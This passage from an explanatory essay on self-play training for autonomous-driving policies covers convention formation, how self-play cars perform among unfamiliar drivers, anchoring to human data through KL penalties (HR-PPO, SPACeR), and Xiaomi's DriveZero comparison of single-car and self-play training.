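Neither convention is better. Suppose that early in self-play the copies steer right with probability $p$. Steering right is then worth $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ and steering left is worth $(1-p) - 2p = 1 - 3p$, so right is better whenever $p$ is above one half. A network that starts at 51 per cent will learn to steer right every time, and one that starts at 49 per cent will learn to steer left. If many teams each train a fleet this way, about half the fleets will steer right and half will steer left, and cars from the same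 fleet will not crash into each other.

Two cars from fleets with different conventions crash whenever they meet. If nine cars in ten on a road steer right, a right-steering car crashes in one meeting out of ten and a left-steering car in nine out of ten. More self-play doesn't help, because a fleet whose cars never crash into each other gets no training signal to change its convention.

This game, unlike the merge game, requires both cars to do the same thing, which is easy for cars that share a network. Testing copies of that network together therefore can't show whether their convention would work with other cars or people.

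On a real road, a car could see the other car drift left and do the same. But it learns this response only if it meets such drivers in training, and it won't meet them if it trains only with copies that always steer right. The Tartu cars' private rules about who goes first at a junction are the same kind of convention as always steering right.

Cars can learn to drive safely without learning human conventions. *Nocturne* (2022), which introduced a simulator based on recorded traffic, suggested that human-like conventions might emerge once simulated cars drove safely. But in the passing game both conventions are perfectly safe, so safety can't favour the human one. Cornelisse and colleagues note that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

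### Putting a self-play car in unfamiliar traffic

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested how a self-play network performs among drivers it did not encounter in training. They trained it for 100 billion transitions with a simple reward for reaching a goal without crashing or leaving the road. They had it drive one car in each of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, chosen because many paths crossed or vehicles came close to colliding. In each test, a different kind of driver controlled the other vehicles.

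One of these drivers was a second network that could drive in three styles. It had trained separately, by self-play with random reward weights, as Gigaflow's network did. Another was SMART, a network that imitates human drivers. The replayed humans only repeated their recorded paths. The table counts only collisions that were the tested car's fault, which excludes most cases where another vehicle hit it from behind.

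| Drivers of the other vehicles | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the network | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Second self-play network, aggressive | 3.6% | 79.3% |
| Second self-play network, normal | 5.0% | 73.7% |
| Second self-play network, cautious | 5.1% | 69.6% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Replayed humans | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The results with the second self-play network most resemble the passing game. Each network trained among copies of itself in the same simulator, yet the first caused about as many collisions with the second as with the Intelligent Driver Model. But the two networks also had different rewards and controls, so pairing networks trained with the same reward from different random starts would be a cleaner test of convention.

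Unfamiliarity explains only part of the increase, because the network's copies are also unusually easy to drive among. When SMART drove the test car, it caused collisions in 3.5 per cent of scenes among the self-play cars and 14.3 per cent among Intelligent Driver Model cars, although it had trained with neither. For a rule-based planner called PDM, the figures were 0.9 and 1.7 per cent. Switching from self-play traffic to the Intelligent Driver Model therefore multiplied collisions by about two for PDM, four for SMART and eight for the self-play network. By this rough estimate, the network's dependence on its copies multiplied its collisions by a further two to four.

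Further training didn't remove this dependence. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the network at intervals during the 100 billion transitions. It hardly ever caused a collision among copies of itself, but its collision rate among Intelligent Driver Model cars stayed about ten times higher and did not steadily decline. The gap was even larger when the reward included terms for comfort and lane-keeping.

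They credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with making its cars more robust, but their own smaller experiment gives little support for this. The second network was trained with such weights, and in its normal style it still caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of scenes among Intelligent Driver Model cars. Gigaflow trained for ten times as many transitions and included drivers who made mistakes, which may matter more.

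Checking the network's choices while it drives helped more. PDM assumes that other vehicles will keep their current speed and direction, tries out 15 ways of following the lane, and picks the best. Distelzweig and colleagues let PDM drive until all 15 failed, then chose among the self-play network's eight most likely actions by simulating each one second ahead. This combination caused collisions in 0.8 per cent of scenes among Intelligent Driver Model cars and 11.5 per cent among replayed humans. It reached nearly as many goals as the network alone among the Intelligent Driver Model cars, and more among the replayed humans.

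### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Another approach is to change the training itself. Researchers first train a network to imitate recorded drivers, and then penalise the self-play network when its action probabilities differ from those of the imitator, which serves as an anchor. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

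It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

In the passing game, suppose the anchor steers right 90 per cent of the time. At $p = 1/2$ the reward doesn't favour either side, so even the weakest penalty will tip the network towards the right. If chance has already lowered $p$ to 0.45, the reward pulls it to the left with a strength of $3 - 6p = 0.3$. A penalty of $\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{network})$ pulls it to the right with a strength of

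$$\lambda\left(\frac{0.9}{0.45} - \frac{0.1}{0.55}\right) \approx 1.8\,\lambda,$$

which is stronger whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.17. The human data only has to settle a choice that the reward leaves open, and self-play can teach the rest of driving. This is one reason to expect that a small amount of data will do.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to driving as human-regularised PPO. Policies trained only by imitation tend to crash when they control many cars at once, so the method trains by self-play and uses imitation only to keep the policy close to human driving. The cars became more human-like and coordinated better with replayed human drivers. Training took five days for 140 million transitions in 200 scenes, and the simulator ran at only 2,000 steps per second, which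 made it hard to test how much human data the method needs.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, used a much stronger anchor: a large traffic model trained on Waymo's recordings that receives the whole scene. The self-play network $\pi_\theta$ receives only what is near its own car. Each car's reward and the training objective are

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t), \qquad J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

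where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the anchor and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its influence. The anchor rates every action of every car, which eases the credit assignment problem, since a car gets feedback on its own driving at each step instead of waiting for a crash or an arrival.

They trained on 10,000 scenes for a billion steps and scored the result with Waymo's realism measure, which compares simulated speeds, distances and road positions with recorded ones.

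| Method | Realism score | Distance from recorded paths |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| CAT-K, the imitator used as anchor | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

SPACeR's network has about 65,000 weights, a fiftieth of its anchor's size, and simulates nine times as many scenes per second. Nearly all of the improvement in realism came from the divergence penalty. Adding only the $\alpha$ term to the task reward left realism slightly lower than with the task reward alone. With the penalty in place, the researchers could even remove the reward for reaching a goal. Even a weak anchor, with 300,000 weights and a realism score of 0.64, produced cars that scored 0.73.

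However, the realism score measures how closely simulated driving resembles recordings, not how well cars interact with people. Chang and colleagues show a simulated car that legally drives straight on but scores badly because the recorded driver turned into a car park. Where sensor noise makes recorded vehicles appear to collide, simulated cars score higher if they collide too. Moreover, the network under test drives all the vehicles in the scene, so even a high score only reflects how the network drives among copies of itself.

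The SPACeR paper also used SPACeR's cars as traffic for 38 other planners, including 18 trained by self-play. The planners' scores in replayed traffic agreed less with their scores among SPACeR's cars than with their scores among cars driven by CAT-K. The paper takes this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more, but less accurate scores would also agree less.

A related method learns the reward from human driving. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) train a second network to tell recorded driving from simulated driving, and reward the cars when it mistakes their driving for recorded driving. The second network usually identifies the simulated cars correctly, so the reward tends to be negative, which gives the cars an incentive to end the run early by crashing or leaving the road. The researchers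 therefore add an offset, which they recalculate during training to keep the average reward at a chosen level.

### Half an hour of human data

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving data self-play needs. They trained imitators on between ten minutes and 30 hours of Waymo's recordings and used each as the anchor for a 650,000-weight network. The reward was 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. During training, the network controlled all road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, for 20 billion transitions, or about 63 years of experience. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

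They penalised $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{network})$, whereas SPACeR penalises $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{network}\,\|\,\text{human})$. Their penalty grows without limit as the network's probability of choosing an action that people use approaches zero, while SPACeR's mainly discourages actions that people avoid.

The table shows results on 10,000 new scenes, as percentages. In the last three columns, one car ran the network and all other road users replayed their recorded paths.

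| Human data | Collisions among copies | Collisions in replayed traffic | Of which at fault | Left the road in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Thirty minutes of data brought most of the benefit. A version of SMART trained on 52 days of driving, 2,500 times as much, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of the replayed scenes and collided in 6.1 per cent of scenes among its own copies. The human data made the self-play cars more compatible with people and also safer with each other.

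But the cars left the road about twice as often with human data as without it. With 30 minutes of data, the combined rate of at-fault collisions and road departures in replayed traffic fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. Every training scene also took its road layout, starting positions and destinations from real recordings, which are not counted in the 30 minutes.

Some of the improvement may come from slower driving. Cars trained with the human anchor took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for cars trained by plain self-play, which tended to drive very fast and squeeze through narrow gaps. Only 2 per cent of the anchored cars' collisions involved a change of speed above 15 mph, compared with 23 per cent for plain self-play. In the researchers' videos, the anchored cars also left longer gaps and yielded at intersections. Training a network with a speed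 penalty but no human data would help separate the effect of caution from the effect of shared conventions.

Replayed human drivers are an imperfect substitute for real ones because they don't react to other cars. The test can penalise a car for a reasonable merge that a real driver would have slowed down to allow. It can also miss bad driving, because a car that would force everyone behind it to brake in real traffic doesn't delay vehicles on fixed paths. Counting only at-fault collisions removes some of the unfair penalties but doesn't help detect the bad driving that the test misses.

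On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored cars' at-fault rate rose from 0.7 per cent to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute some of this to replayed vehicles that cut in so abruptly that no driver could have avoided them. They did not test the cars with real people, and they leave open whether the results would hold on real roads.

### One controlled car or up to eleven

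Training a car among copies of itself may not be worthwhile if it will mostly drive among cars and people that do not run the same network. *DriveZero*, a September 2026 report from the carmaker Xiaomi, contains the most direct recent comparison of training with and without copies. One version of its driving policy controlled a single car per scene during training, while the other cars followed either the Intelligent Driver Model or their recorded paths. In the self-play version, the same policy also drove up to ten of the other vehicles.

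Both versions used PPO and the same simulator, but they received different amounts of training. The single-car version had 2,400 updates with 196,608 scenes running in parallel, while the self-play version had 4,800 updates with 49,152 scenes. If each scene ran for the same length of time in every update, self-play had half as much simulated traffic, although each moment of it could provide experience from up to eleven cars.

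The team tested both on three sets of nuPlan scenes, once with the other vehicles replaying their recorded paths and once with most of them following the Intelligent Driver Model. Scores are out of 100.

| Scenes | Other vehicles | One controlled car | Self-play | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118) | Replayed | 95.16 | 95.09 | −0.07 |
| Val14 (1,118) | Reactive | 94.25 | 93.92 | −0.33 |
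| Test14-hard (272) | Replayed | 89.97 | 90.04 | +0.07 |
| Test14-hard (272) | Reactive | 89.18 | 88.96 | −0.22 |
| Test14-random (261) | Replayed | 94.50 | 95.04 | +0.54 |
| Test14-random (261) | Reactive | 95.00 | 95.63 | +0.63 |
| Mean | | 93.01 | 93.11 | +0.10 |

Each version did better in three of the six evaluations, and the team concludes that self-play brought no consistent advantage. Even the largest difference, 0.63 points, is small. In a set of 261 scenes, turning one complete failure into a perfect run adds 0.38 points, so turning two into perfect runs would add more than 0.63. The self-play version in the table is the best of four. The other three, trained with added disturbances or data augmentation, averaged between 92.2 and 92.4.

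As in Gigaflow's nuPlan test, the policy drives only one car, so these scores measure whether training among copies of itself makes it a better individual driver. They were unlikely to reveal an advantage in cooperation. The 2018 motorway simulation, which produced a near tie, was better suited to that because up to eleven controlled cars shared the road.

The tests also favour the single-car version, which trained among the same two kinds of traffic that it met in the evaluation. *DriveZero* attributes the small benefit of self-play to this feature of nuPlan. Skill in dealing with other drivers also makes little difference in these scenes. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, PDM scores 92.1 on Val14 in reactive traffic even though it can't change lanes. On their own interactive scenes, it scored 24 among Intelligent Driver Model cars, compared with 45 for the self-play network. The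 *DriveZero* self-play version kept up on nuPlan despite these disadvantages, which is mildly encouraging.

Xiaomi's team chose self-play for the version it put in a small fleet of real cars, reasoning that copies of the network respond more naturally than recorded or formula-driven cars. The team demonstrated the system on a crowded city road but reported no road results for the single-car version.

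Cornelisse and colleagues trained a network to drive a single car among replayed recordings of people's paths, then tested it both in that traffic and among its own copies. In replayed traffic, it caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes, less than half the rate of the self-play cars with a human anchor. When it drove every car, its rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, while self-play with at least 30 minutes of human data kept collisions among copies at 0.2 per cent or less.

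Plain self-play, without human data, had a collision rate of 1.0 per cent among its own copies, about the same as the copied policy. The comparison is rough because collisions may have been counted slightly differently in the two cases. Still, it suggests that training cars together did not by itself make them safer with each other than copies of a car trained alone, and that the human anchor contributed much of the improvement even in traffic without humans.
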